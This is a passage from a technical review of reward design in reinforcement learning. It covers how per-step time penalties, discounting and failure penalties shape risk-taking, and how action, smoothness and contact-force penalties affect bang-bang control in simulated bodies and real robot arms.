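| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
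| 20 | 18% | 2.0% | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 100% | 10% |

The columns match closely for small savings because a penalty of 1 per step, discounted and continued forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Rewarding only the goal ranks plans as if a crashed agent kept receiving this penalty forever. Choosing γ = 0.99 makes a crash count as much as about 100 steps, whether or not the designer thought about crashes.

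The result 20/D is approximate because a crash also ends the step penalties early. For example, a safe route might take 100 steps and a risky one 80, with crashes on the risky route happening after 30 steps. With D = 100, a crash adds a penalty of 100 but avoids 50 steps of penalty, so the agent accepts a failure rate of up to 40%, twice what the simple formula gives.

The same reasoning explains the choice in Russell and Norvig's grid. The rewards at the two exits differ by 2 and each step subtracts 0.04, so ending at the bad exit instead of the good one lowers the total reward as much as 50 extra steps would. Going straight up saves 4.6 steps on average, which would make up for a 9.2-percentage-point increase in the chance of failure. The actual increase is 10.9 points, so the agent goes around.

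### Discounting as a taste for gambles

The two kinds of time pressure differ when the arrival time is uncertain, even if the agent always arrives. Suppose one route always takes 100 steps, and another takes 10 or 190 with equal probability. An undiscounted penalty of 1 per step gives both routes an expected return of −100, so the agent has no preference.

With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the certain 100-step route is worth about 0.37. The uncertain route is worth 0.90 if it takes 10 steps and 0.15 if it takes 190, or 0.53 on average. Arriving 90 steps early adds much more value than arriving 90 steps late removes, because the value of arriving falls more slowly as the trip gets longer. The agent would choose the uncertain route over any certain route longer than 64 steps, even though the uncertain route takes 100 steps on average.

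The effect is weaker when the spread of arrival times is small compared with 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999, the same gamble is worth as much as a trip that always takes 96 steps. At γ = 0.99, an even chance of 90 or 110 steps is worth about as much as a trip that always takes 99.5. Discounting is therefore most likely to change an agent's route when delays are rare but long, as with a shortcut through a door that is sometimes locked.

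### Dead ends

An agent that crashes never arrives, which is the extreme case of arriving late. Discounting makes this outcome worth 0. If the agent instead receives an undiscounted penalty that continues forever after a crash, any plan that might crash has an infinite expected total penalty. A plan that crashes once in a million trips then scores the same as one that crashes on every trip.

Researchers in automated planning encountered this problem in their standard model of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost, the stochastic shortest path problem. The model assumes that the agent can still reach the goal from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops this assumption and defines a dead end as a state from which no policy can reach the goal. If the agent can avoid dead ends entirely from its starting state, minimizing expected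 cost still works, because any plan that risks a dead end has infinite expected cost and is rejected. If some risk is unavoidable, the designer has to choose between a finite and an infinite penalty for reaching a dead end.

A finite penalty D sets how much an agent loses by failing. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have a ticket. A private jet would almost certainly get them there on time. An ordinary flight with a connection is much cheaper, but they might miss the connection. Since missing the concert would lose them only the price of the ticket, they should take the ordinary flight.

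The finite version needs one adjustment. Suppose D is 100 and, in some state, the only action costs 1.01 and leads to a dead end 99% of the time and to the goal 1% of the time. Its expected cost is 1.01 + 99, or 100.01, so this state would count as worse than a dead end although the agent might still reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay D and give up whenever carrying on would cost more:

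J(s) = min { D, min over actions of (cost of the action + expected J of the next state) }

An infinite penalty suits their other example, a climb of Mount Everest, where failure means death. They rank plans first by the probability of reaching the goal. If plans are equally likely to succeed, they prefer the one with the lowest expected cost, counting only the trips that reach the goal. Time pressure therefore cannot make the agent take an avoidable risk. The drawback is that the smallest improvement in safety justifies any delay. For example, a plan that succeeds 99.9% of the time and takes a year beats one that succeeds 99.8% of the time and takes an hour.

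Kolobov and colleagues proved that every problem has a threshold above which the finite penalty D gives exactly the policies that put reaching the goal first. In Russell and Norvig's grid, the policy with no risk becomes the best when the penalty per step is below 0.0221, so the threshold is a crash penalty about 90 times the step penalty.

Below the threshold, a finite penalty guarantees little about safety. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with two actions. One costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while the other costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner could return either, and its score would be the same whether it chose the safe action or the risky one.

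They know of no principled way to choose D in advance, but a guess often works. On the 21 standard planning problems they tested, most with unavoidable dead ends, D = 500 always gave a policy that was also best under the infinite penalty, and computing it was at least ten times faster. These problems had known rules and modest costs, so 500 was large compared with anything else in them. A designer of a robot's reward can't assume these conditions hold.

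### Why the penalty must grow with the delay before failure

Discounting makes the choice harder when a crash becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop has already failed, but the agent receives the penalty only at the collision. If the collision comes H steps later, discounting multiplies the penalty by γ^H.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large the penalty must be. In their model nothing is random, rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and after a failure the agent receives −C on every step for ever. Once failure is unavoidable, it comes within H steps. A doomed agent can therefore collect at most r_max for H steps before the penalty starts, and a safe agent gets at least r_min for ever. Safety is always the better choice if

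C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

If an agent's rewards are between −1 and 0, as with a per-step penalty, and γ = 0.99, C must be above 1.11 for a delay of 10 steps. This is equivalent to a single penalty of 111 at the moment of the crash. The single penalty rises to 273 for a delay of 100 steps and to about 15,000 for a delay of 500 steps.

Thomas and colleagues note that the delay between a car's collision becoming unavoidable and the crash itself can be no longer than the time the car needs to stop. A car travelling at 22.4 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 4.5 seconds. That is 45 steps for a controller that acts 10 times a second, and at γ = 0.99, discounting leaves 64% of the crash penalty at the moment the collision becomes unavoidable. For a controller that acts 125 times a second, it is about 560 steps, and only 0.4% of the penalty is left. Speeding up the controller without changing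 γ or the penalty therefore makes the discounted crash penalty much smaller.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a more general class of systems. If failure always comes within a bounded time after it becomes unavoidable, any penalty above some finite size makes every optimal policy safe. The penalty given by the paper's bound grows exponentially with the longest such delay divided by the agent's time horizon.

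Their simplest example is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the edge, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. With a time horizon of 1 and the sizes and speeds they use, a fall lasting 1 unit requires a penalty of about 4.4, a fall of 2 units requires 13.7, and a fall of 5 units requires 295. A longer time horizon helps only up to a point, because the agent also gives more weight to the reward it loses on the long drive along the shelf.

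This last effect matters for any reward with time pressure. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the desired position and 0 elsewhere, any failure penalty above zero was enough. When the reward instead penalized high speed and thruster use, the failure penalty had to be at least 136. Negative rewards in safe states make staying safe less attractive, and a per-step penalty gives a negative reward in every safe state except the goal. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalizing the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable. For the robot on the shelf, this means applying the penalty when it goes over the edge rather than when it hits the floor.

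Both calculations leave out chance. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include it, for tasks without discounting that end at either a goal or an unsafe state. Their formula sets the reward for an unsafe ending to the lower of r_min and

(r_min − r_max) · L/K

Here L is the longest average time any policy can take to finish, and K measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. K is 1 when moves always work as intended and approaches 0 as the outcome becomes a matter of luck. A long task or an unreliable robot therefore needs a larger penalty. Any penalty above the formula's value provably gives the lowest possible failure rate. The paper also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong, since an agent one step from a goal worth +1 has no reason to step into lava, even if the penalty is small. The formula is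 better read as a safe upper limit on the penalty needed.

Because L and K are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty during training from the highest and lowest returns it expects. They tested this in a grid with lava, where the agent got +1 at the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one 25% of the time. Fixed penalties near zero led to unsafe policies and short episodes, while penalties near 5 slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the researchers made random actions more frequent.

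### Limiting the failure rate directly

In theory, a penalty larger than necessary does no harm as long as the agent can avoid failure completely. In practice, Massiani and colleagues warn, the agent may explore poorly and the calculations may become numerically unstable. They also expect large penalties to distort the best policy when chance makes some failures unavoidable. The agent will then accept long delays for tiny reductions in risk, as it would with an infinite penalty.

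A designer may accept a failure rate of 1% but not 5%. A penalty controls the failure rate only indirectly, because the rate also depends on which routes exist and how much time each one saves. Collision penalties in driving rewards have the same problem. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, criticizes finite penalties for this reason and considers policies that always minimize failure too conservative. He instead minimizes the expected cost subject to a limit ε on the probability of failure.

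The best policy under such a limit may choose randomly between routes. Suppose a fast route fails 5% of the time, a slow route never fails, and the limit is 1%. The quickest policy that meets the limit takes the fast route on one trip in five. Time pressure therefore raises the failure rate to the limit, and a designer who sets a limit of 1% should expect about 1% of trips to fail wherever risk saves time.

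No penalty reliably produces this mixture. The agent always takes the fast route when the penalty is below the indifference point, and never takes it when the penalty is above. At that point both routes score the same, so every mixture is equally good, including always taking the fast route. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties are suitable for ruling out failure but not for holding it to a chosen level above zero. Otsubo computes the mixture by treating the problem as a two-player game, using an approximation that never exceeds the limit.

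A trained agent may exceed a limit even when its objective includes that limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach goals among obstacles, where a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared an ordinary learning algorithm, two algorithms designed to keep collisions within a limit, and their own learned penalty, with 10 training runs each. Even with the limit set to zero, both constrained algorithms took short, risky paths and had fairly high failure rates, similar to the ordinary algorithm's. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but led to lower returns, partly because the robot also received reward for moving toward the goal.

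## Simulated bodies that learn to use full force

An agent controlling a simulated body chooses how much force to use, unlike an agent in a grid world, which only chooses where to go. In a two-legged walker with a motor at each joint, for example, the agent sets the force of every motor many times a second. Researchers had often noticed that trained agents set the motors to their limits. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) investigated why this happens and how much worse an agent performs if it can use only full force. They traced the behaviour mainly to rewards that don't penalize force, whether or not those rewards include a term for time.

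### Why free force leads to full force

Seyde and colleagues start from the maximum principle, which also gave the fastest motion of the mass. Let a be the action, a motor command between −1 and 1, and let the reward at each moment be r(s) − c(a). Here r depends only on the state of the body, and c is the cost of the action. They assume that a command affects the body's acceleration in proportion to its size. The part of the Hamiltonian that depends on the action is then

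σa − c(a)

where σ is the return that one more unit of force would add at that moment. It has the same role as λ₂, the price of velocity, in the example of the mass. The best action maximises this expression, so it depends on the form of the cost:

| Cost of the action | Best action | Resulting control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if σ is positive, −1 if σ is negative | Bang-bang |
| The size of a, ignoring its sign | 0 if σ is between −1 and 1, otherwise the limit in the direction of σ | Bang-off-bang |
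| a² | σ/2, cut off at −1 and 1 | Usually smooth |

If σ is 0.6, the best actions under the three costs are 1, 0 and 0.3. When force has no cost, even a tiny benefit justifies using all of it. Under the squared cost, the first bit of force adds almost no cost and each further bit adds more, so the best action grows gradually with σ until it reaches the limit at σ = 2. If the designer multiplies the squared cost by a weight k, the limit comes at σ = 2k, so a small k prevents full force only when force has little benefit.

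Time doesn't appear in this calculation. The reward r(s) could be for standing upright or for walking at a set speed. A penalty of −1 per step leads to bang-bang control because it, too, depends only on the state and not on the force used. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) sets out the same three cases and notes that many robotics tasks have penalties that depend only on the state.

The exception is again a singular arc, where σ stays at zero for a while. This can happen when a pole is already balanced and the agent is earning the full reward. A reward with no action cost then gives the agent no reason to use or avoid full force.

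### Agents that can only use the extremes

Seyde and colleagues used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that includes a cart with a pole, a cheetah, a dog and a humanoid. Six of the eight rewards include no penalty for using force. The usual policy for such tasks draws each motor's command from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), so it can choose any force. The researchers replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip, which can choose only −1 or 1, meaning full force in one direction or the other. They made this change in four of the leading learning algorithms of the time: PPO, SAC and MPO, which learned from measurements of the body's state, and DreamerV2, which learned from camera images.

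On most tasks, the agents limited to full force scored about as well as the ordinary ones. One exception was a cart-pole task with a penalty for using force. The limited agents swung the pole up and kept it there, but they were penalized for full force on every step because they could not use less. Limited agents trained with SAC also did worse on the cart-pole tasks, and those trained with DreamerV2 did worse on a task of spinning an object with a finger.

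The ordinary agents had mostly learned to use full force anyway. Seyde and colleagues took the commands that trained MPO agents gave over 1,000 steps and sorted them into 11 bins, running from one limit to the other. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the ordinary agents consistently chose commands at the extremes. On the cart-pole task with an action cost, the agent used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to balance it, in line with the calculation. The humanoid's behaviour varied between joints and between training runs.

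An agent might also use full force because large movements help it discover rewards during training. To reduce the influence of exploration, the researchers trained new agents to copy fully trained ordinary agents. Some students could use any force, while others had to learn the teachers' commands after they were converted to the two extremes. Both groups did about equally well on every task except the humanoid, so any intermediate forces the teachers used on those tasks mattered little to their scores.

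These tasks still contain some time pressure, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps and a body that gets up to speed sooner collects more reward. In the experiments, bodies learn to use full force without an explicit time term in the reward, but the claim that they can do so without any time pressure rests on the calculation.

### How much comes from the reward

Later work shows the reward is only part of the explanation. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained agents on a version of the mass on a line, with a penalty of −1 per step. The best bang-bang controller took 30.3 steps on average. The trained agents took 31.6, about as many as a perfect controller limited to 90% of the force, but they used more than 90% of the available force on only 32% of steps.

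Shamass had suspected that SAC learns too slowly near the force limits because the function that keeps its commands in range flattens out there. A change to the learning rule removed this obstacle, and the altered agents used at least 90% of the available force on 99% of steps, but they reached the target in only 2% of test runs. An agent that always pushes at full force can still be very slow, because most of the difficulty in a minimum-time problem is switching direction at the right moment.

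The learning algorithm can also produce extreme actions that the task doesn't require. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to make a simulated body with 80 leg muscles match a recording of a person walking. The reward included no action penalty and no bonus for finishing early. About 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit, although some of these commands were for muscles at rest, since a muscle's lower limit is zero. When the researchers switched to a Beta distribution, which covers only the allowed range, the share fell to 15% and the return was slightly higher.

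Part of the cause was PPO's entropy bonus, an extra reward for random actions that keeps the agent exploring. The program calculated the bonus before it cut the commands down to the allowed range, so the agent could get a larger bonus by spreading its commands far beyond the limits. He and colleagues then trained agents with a smooth function in place of the cut-off. The share of commands near a limit was 71% with the same bonus, 30% with no bonus, and 19% when the bonus was calculated from the commands actually carried out. So the lack of a penalty on force allows extreme actions but doesn't determine how often an agent uses them. With 80 muscles, many combinations of commands can produce nearly the same step, so gentle and forceful combinations probably earn similar rewards.

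### Robustness in simulation

Control engineers often object to bang-bang control because a delay or a faulty sensor can make the machine overshoot. In the first of two kinds of test, Seyde and colleagues trained both kinds of agent in simulations with different masses, body shapes, friction and damping, and both learned about equally well. This shows that bang-bang control can suit many bodies, but the test doesn't measure brittleness, because each agent trained on the body it would control.

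The second test does measure brittleness. The agents trained with perfect sensors and then had to act with one fault at a time:

- sensor readings that arrived six steps late
- readings with random noise added
- readings that froze or dropped to zero for five steps at a time
- a controller that acted only a tenth to a quarter as often, depending on the body

Agents limited to full force kept about the same share of their normal score as ordinary agents.

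Seyde and colleagues suggest that the body smooths the input. For example, if a motor switches a mass's acceleration along a line between 5 m/s² and −5 m/s² every 0.02 seconds, the mass's velocity changes by only 0.1 m/s between switches, and it moves back and forth by only half a millimetre.

This protection depends on what the agent controls. If each command sets a velocity instead of an acceleration, flipping between 1 m/s and −1 m/s moves the mass 20 mm each time. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) found in *Growing Q-Networks* that agents in simulated robot-arm tasks with velocity commands performed poorly when they could choose only between the two extremes, and did well only after they got finer choices.

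The 2021 comparison is also weak for the walker and the quadruped, because their ordinary agents were themselves close to bang-bang, so the sensor test mostly compared one aggressive agent with another. In a further, more informative experiment with the same two bodies, the researchers trained ordinary agents with a penalty on squared force, a penalty on the change from one command to the next, or both. The penalties produced smaller forces and smoother changes but made the agents only slightly more robust to the sensor faults. The penalised quadruped also did worse on the original reward.

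Newer methods have had somewhat better results. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared difference between the actions a policy picks in consecutive states. They add this penalty to the training objective and leave the reward unchanged. Their smoothness score, from *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is high when the commands contain strong, rapid oscillations. Their method, CATS, lowered this score by 63% on average across five tasks and two algorithms, without reducing the average return on any of them.

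They then added noise to the sensor readings of two simulated bodies, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker. At the highest noise level, SAC agents on Hopper lost 58% of their return without CATS and 39% with it. Across both bodies and both algorithms, smoothing reduced the loss by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the smoothed agents still lost a large part of their performance.

### Heat, wear and a real arm

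The scores in these simulations leave out heat, wear and, on most of the 2021 tasks, energy. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of its torque (turning force). Suppose one controller holds a motor at half torque, and another applies full torque, forwards three quarters of the time and backwards the rest. Both average half torque, but the second produces four times as much heat. A heavy body may move almost identically under both, so a simulated test would not reveal the difference.

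Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured this problem on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. With a 5 kg load and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, a standard learned controller overheated a motor and shut the robot down after 19 minutes. A controller trained with a penalty on predicted motor temperatures walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and drew 142 W instead of 244 W. The standard controller wasn't a bang-bang controller, and its reward already penalized joint power, but those penalties hadn't kept the load on the hottest motors low enough.

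An agent can't easily learn about heat from experience, because motors warm up slowly and a training episode lasts only a few seconds. Ségas and colleagues estimate that an extra 10 W of heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds but by about 20 degrees in the long run. They therefore calculated the temperatures the motors would eventually reach and penalised the highest one. Wear also builds up slowly. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that its robot, which learns directly on hardware, gradually wore holes in its own feet.

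Rapidly changing commands can also make a controller fail outright. Ahn and colleagues trained policies in simulation to move a Franka robot arm to a target and hold it there for a second, then tested them on the real arm, using 36 targets. They did not use domain randomisation, a technique that randomly varies the simulation's physical parameters during training. The table compares ordinary PPO with CATS and with CAPS, an older smoothing method.

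| Policy | Within 10 cm, simulation | Within 10 cm, real arm | Within 5 cm, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| PPO with CAPS | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| PPO with CATS | 100% | 72.2% | 16.7% |

The ordinary policy was extremely brittle, although this did not show in its success rate within 10 cm in simulation. The real arm oscillated more than the simulated one and could not stay near the target. In a second task, the arm had to place a cube but did not have to hold its position afterwards. The results were similar, with 4 successes out of 10 for PPO, 6 for CAPS and 5 for CATS. The failures came from oscillation, not necessarily from full force, and even the smoothed policies rarely got within 5 cm.

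### When a penalty costs performance

According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), the prevailing way to reduce jerky commands in walking robots is to add a penalty on how fast the commands change. This penalty takes manual tuning to balance smoothness against the task. Filtering the commands also removes jitter, but it makes the robot respond less well to a push. A robot recovering from a stumble may need a large force immediately, as the mass does on its switching curve.

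The penalties can prevent useful movements as well as wasteful ones. *Athena-WBC* (2026) describes controllers for an 80 kg humanoid that imitates recorded human movements. On a set of difficult movements, removing the penalties on effort and abrupt changes raised the success rate from 91.8% to 95.3%. It also nearly tripled the average squared change between successive commands, from 0.54 to 1.46, and the developers judged the result unfit for a real robot. Their final controller succeeded on 94.9% of the movements, with an average squared change of 1.03. It learned partly from one specialist controller, which they trained for fast movements without the effort penalties. The specialist's training used a milder term that penalised only sudden changes in how fast the commands were changing.

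Ségas and colleagues ran into a similar limit with the Go2. They tried a penalty on squared torque and raised its weight as far as they could while the robot still learned to walk on all the training terrains. In simulation with a 5 kg load, this lowered the predicted final temperature of the hottest motor from 131 °C to 80 °C, below the shutdown point of about 86 °C. The temperature penalty lowered it to 72 °C because it targeted the hottest motors rather than total torque, but it also made the speed error on stairs 18–19% larger than the standard controller's, or about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s.

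### Penalties that stop an agent from exploring

An action penalty can also stop an agent from learning the task. Seyde and colleagues showed this in 2021 with three tasks whose rewards they made sparse, so that an agent earned nothing until it was already doing fairly well. Ordinary agents solved the cart-pole and walker tasks without an action penalty, but with a squared action penalty they failed on all three tasks and learned to do nothing. Until an agent finds a reward, using force only lowers its return, so standing still gives the best return it has seen.

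Agents limited to full force solved all three tasks despite the penalty. Every action they could choose incurred the same penalty, so they gained nothing by holding back.

Even a very small penalty can have this effect. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid, where a step off the path sent them back to the start. Agents with a memory succeeded in 14–20% of test episodes. When the researchers subtracted 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path, every agent's success rate fell to zero, even though this penalty does not change the best policy. Adding a bonus for visiting new squares raised the success rate of the agents with a memory to 13–59%.

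Several recent methods avoid the problem by teaching the task first and adding the penalties later. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) train an agent on the task reward alone until its progress levels off, then phase in penalties on effort, jerk and abrupt changes. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, agents trained this way had an average success rate of 97.6%, compared with 62.1% for agents trained on the full reward from the start. Ahn and colleagues increase their smoothness penalty steadily from zero. On a four-legged body trained with SAC, their agents reached a return of 4,251, compared with 3,656 without the penalty and 2,572 with the full penalty from the start.

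*Growing Q-Networks* uses full force to help agents explore. Its agents start with only the two extreme commands for each motor and gradually gain more, up to nine levels. On the DeepMind Control Suite with squared action penalties, Seyde and colleagues found that these agents explored better than agents that had nine levels from the start, and ended with better scores than agents that kept only the two extremes. Raising the penalty made their final movements noticeably smoother and only slightly reduced their performance on the original task.

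## Robot arms trained with a penalty for every step

Reaching for a target with a robot arm poses the same problem as moving the mass on a line, except that several joints must stop at once. Vasan and colleagues make the strongest case for training an arm with a plain penalty of −1 per step. They compared this penalty with two more common rewards in simulation, then used it on real robots. Their simulated arms learned to reach the target quickly and stop there, because the task was not finished while the arm was still moving.

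### Three ways to specify a reach

The simulated arm, called Reacher, has two links and moves in a plane. The agent sets the torque at each joint and has to bring the fingertip to a randomly placed target, which is smaller in the hard version of the task. Vasan and colleagues specified the task in three ways:

| Specification | Reward on each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
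| Contact | +1 inside the target, 0 outside | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

They trained 30 agents with each specification, using the same learning algorithm (SAC) and settings. Agents with the distance reward learned fastest, followed by those with the contact reward. Agents with the per-step penalty learned slowest, and their results varied most between runs, because they first had to reach the target by chance.

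In 500 test episodes, however, the final penalty-trained policies reached the target about three times faster than the others on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. They even matched the distance-trained policies on the distance reward in the easy task and beat them in the hard one.

All three specifications reward early arrival, so a stronger incentive to hurry probably doesn't explain the large difference in speed. An agent that enters the target after T steps and stays there earns 1,000 − T from the contact reward and −T from the penalty, so both rank such agents in the same order. The order is also the same with the discount factor γ = 0.99 that Vasan and colleagues used in training, which makes the contact reward worth about 100γ^T and the penalty 100γ^T − 100. The difference in speed probably comes from how well the agents learned, or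 from the requirement to stop.

### When arriving includes stopping

Under the minimum-time specification, the episode doesn't end if the arm swings through the target at speed. The arm loses another 1 for every step it spends braking and coming back, so the best policy slows it down before it reaches the target, as with the mass on the line. When Vasan and colleagues tested agents trained with the other two rewards on this version of the task, the agents often struggled to slow down enough to end the episode.

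A small example shows what an agent could gain if nobody checked its speed. Suppose a fingertip starts at rest half a metre from the target and can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². If it has to stop on the target, the trip takes 0.63 s. If it only has to touch the target, it can accelerate all the way and arrive in 0.45 s, 29% sooner, but it arrives at 2.24 m/s and needs another half metre to stop. At 25 actions per second, the agent saves about four steps of penalty. If the designer allows any arrival speed up to w, the minimum time is

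T = (2√(ad + w²/2) − w)/a

where a is the acceleration limit and d the distance.

| Highest arrival speed allowed | Time | Energy of motion on arrival, compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 s | 0% |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.55 s | 5% |
| 1 m/s | 0.49 s | 20% |
| No limit | 0.45 s | 100% |

Arriving at 2.24 m/s instead of 1 m/s saves only about 0.05 s, roughly one step, and makes any collision five times as energetic. An agent penalized only for time will still arrive at the higher speed, but even a mild penalty on hard impacts would prevent this.

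Two of the four real robots were arms, a UR5 and a Franka, and the other two were small wheeled robots. All of them learned from camera images, and an episode ended when the target filled enough of the image. The threshold was 1.5% for a red blob on a screen in front of the UR5, and 12% for a bean bag on the Franka's table. Speed didn't matter, so an arm could end the episode while moving fast, and the experimenters' program would then move it to a new starting position.

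With this setup, the robots learned from scratch in two to three hours. To make that possible, Vasan and colleagues chose time limits under which a random policy would reach the target at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. On the two arms, the penalty-trained policies were only "marginally faster" than policies rewarded for keeping the target large and central in the image, and they again stayed on target longer. But time on target is a weak test of whether an arm stops, because an arm that kept moving toward the bean bag would make it fill more of the image and would still count as on target.

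In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) warn that if an episode ends when the arm first touches the target, success may be due to luck. They therefore required their simulated arms to stay at the target for the rest of a five-second episode. They compared agents that chose the joint angles directly with agents that chose changes to the current angles. Both kinds reached the target in about 96% of episodes, so a test that ended at first touch would have rated them equal. But the agents that chose angles directly jittered in and out of the target about 22 times per episode, while the others almost never left it.

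A speed condition also has to be strict enough to prevent fast arrivals. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025), a two-joint arm loses 1 unit of reward per step, plus a small penalty for its actions, until its fingertip is near the target and the combined speed of its joints is at most 2 radians per second. A straight half-metre arm turning at the shoulder at that speed still moves its tip at 1 m/s.

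### What the arm does on contact

Vasan and colleagues measured how soon the policies reached the target and how long they stayed there. They did not measure contact force, jerk or wear, or test whether the arms were safe near people. Their results show that a per-step penalty can produce quick and accurate arms, but they do not show how aggressive those arms are. Measuring that would require force sensors and a task that involves touching something.

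Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) used such a task in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with a robot hand instead of an arm. The hand had to press a block with more than 5 N of force, about the weight of half a litre of water. Success earned +1 and ended the episode. Agents trained with only this reward learned quickly but struck the block hard. The reward did not favour building up the force gradually, and any discounting favours exceeding 5 N in a single step.

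Huang and colleagues defined impact as the rise in force from one step to the next, and penalized it:

m = max(0, f′ − f)
penalty = m/(1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

Here f is the force before the step and f′ is the force after it. The penalty is small for a rise well below 2 N and close to m for a large one. The penalty for jumping from 0 to 5 N in one step is about 5, five times the reward for the task. Rising by 1 N on each of five steps brings a total penalty of about 0.6, so the agent still ends with a positive total reward. At 20 steps per second, the gradual rise takes only a fifth of a second longer.

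With the penalty alone, however, the agents learned to touch nothing, much as the simulated bodies with an action penalty learned to stand still. Huang and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for contacts when the penalty was low and the agent had predicted it badly. Agents with this bonus learned as quickly as those without any penalty, and pressed the block gently.

A second version of the task used a block that broke if the impact exceeded 3 N, and breaking it ended the episode with a reward of −0.5. Agents trained with only the task reward never learned this version, because they broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Agents trained with the impact penalty and the bonus learned it in simulation and on a real hand.

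Huang and colleagues say that agents trained only to maximize reward often end up with fast, high-impact, "bang-bang" behaviour. Their experiment supports the claim about high impact, but it didn't vary the time pressure, so it can't show how much of the impact that pressure caused.

More recently, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a simulated UR3e arm to pick small objects out of a person's open palm. The basic reward subtracted the distance to the hand on every step and gave a bonus of 500 for reaching the object, so taking longer lowered the total reward. With this reward, the arm pressed on the hand with more than 50 N, the limit they used for discomfort, in 52% of trials. When they added a term for contact force, the share fell to 13% and the completion time did not change. Most of the excessive force had apparently saved no time, much as the hardest impacts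 in the fingertip example save only about one step.

Doubling the weight on force made the arm overly cautious. The best version kept the doubled weight and added terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand. It exceeded the limit in 0.2% of trials and had the shortest completion time of the safe versions.

Mulkana and colleagues then tested the policy on a real arm in 360 handovers with 12 people, and the force stayed below 10 N. They had added a limit on the arm's kinetic energy, equivalent to a top speed of about 0.8 m/s, because the policy alone could not guarantee safety in simulation when they added randomness to its actions. The real trials therefore show that the policy and the limit together were gentle, but are weaker evidence about the effect of the reward. The limit also made the arm less accurate. In a separate test, only half of its reaches ended within 1 cm of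 the goal, and some participants moved their hands a little to help it.

*Learning to Leverage Compliance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a per-step penalty with force penalties on a real arm that plugs in connectors. The arm earns 1 for a completed insertion and loses 0.01 per step. A separate controller lets the arm give way when it meets resistance, and the policy can push against a contact while the controller backs off. One penalty applies for as long as this conflict lasts, and another applies to the worst moment of sideways pushing in each step. With the paper's settings, pushing sideways at 5 cm/s against a force of 10 N incurs a penalty of 0.1, as much as ten steps of delay. So the arm should learn to back off and realign if that takes less than a second.

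The arm succeeded in 94% of trials over four kinds of connector. In successful trials, its peak forces were about 30% lower than the comparison method's, and its peak torques about 64% lower. When Wang and colleagues kept the controller fixed and changed only the reward, adding the conflict penalty roughly halved the conflict between policy and controller. This is better evidence that the reward itself made a difference.

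### Learning where to hurry

An arm can move quickly through empty space and still need to touch things slowly. Shirasaka, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPace*, tested what happens when it hurries everywhere. Their two-armed robot had learned to stack cups, place a cup on a plate and put away socks by imitating people. It had no reward for speed. They kept the paths that the policy chose and changed only the timing, with 50 trials for each version:

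| Timing | Successes out of 50 |
|---|---|
| As fast as the robot's joints allow | 1 |
| All motion at 5/3 of the demonstrated speed | 4 |
| All motion at a third of the demonstrated speed | 22 |
| Fast, with a speed limit near contact | 32 |

The version with a speed limit near contact took about half as long as the slow one on four of the five commands. In one stage of the cup stacking, the robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials when the limit was 1 cm/s, 19 when it was 2 cm/s and 7 when it was 4 cm/s. The policy was brittle when it ran faster than the motions it had learned from, but a policy that could practise at the higher speed might behave differently.

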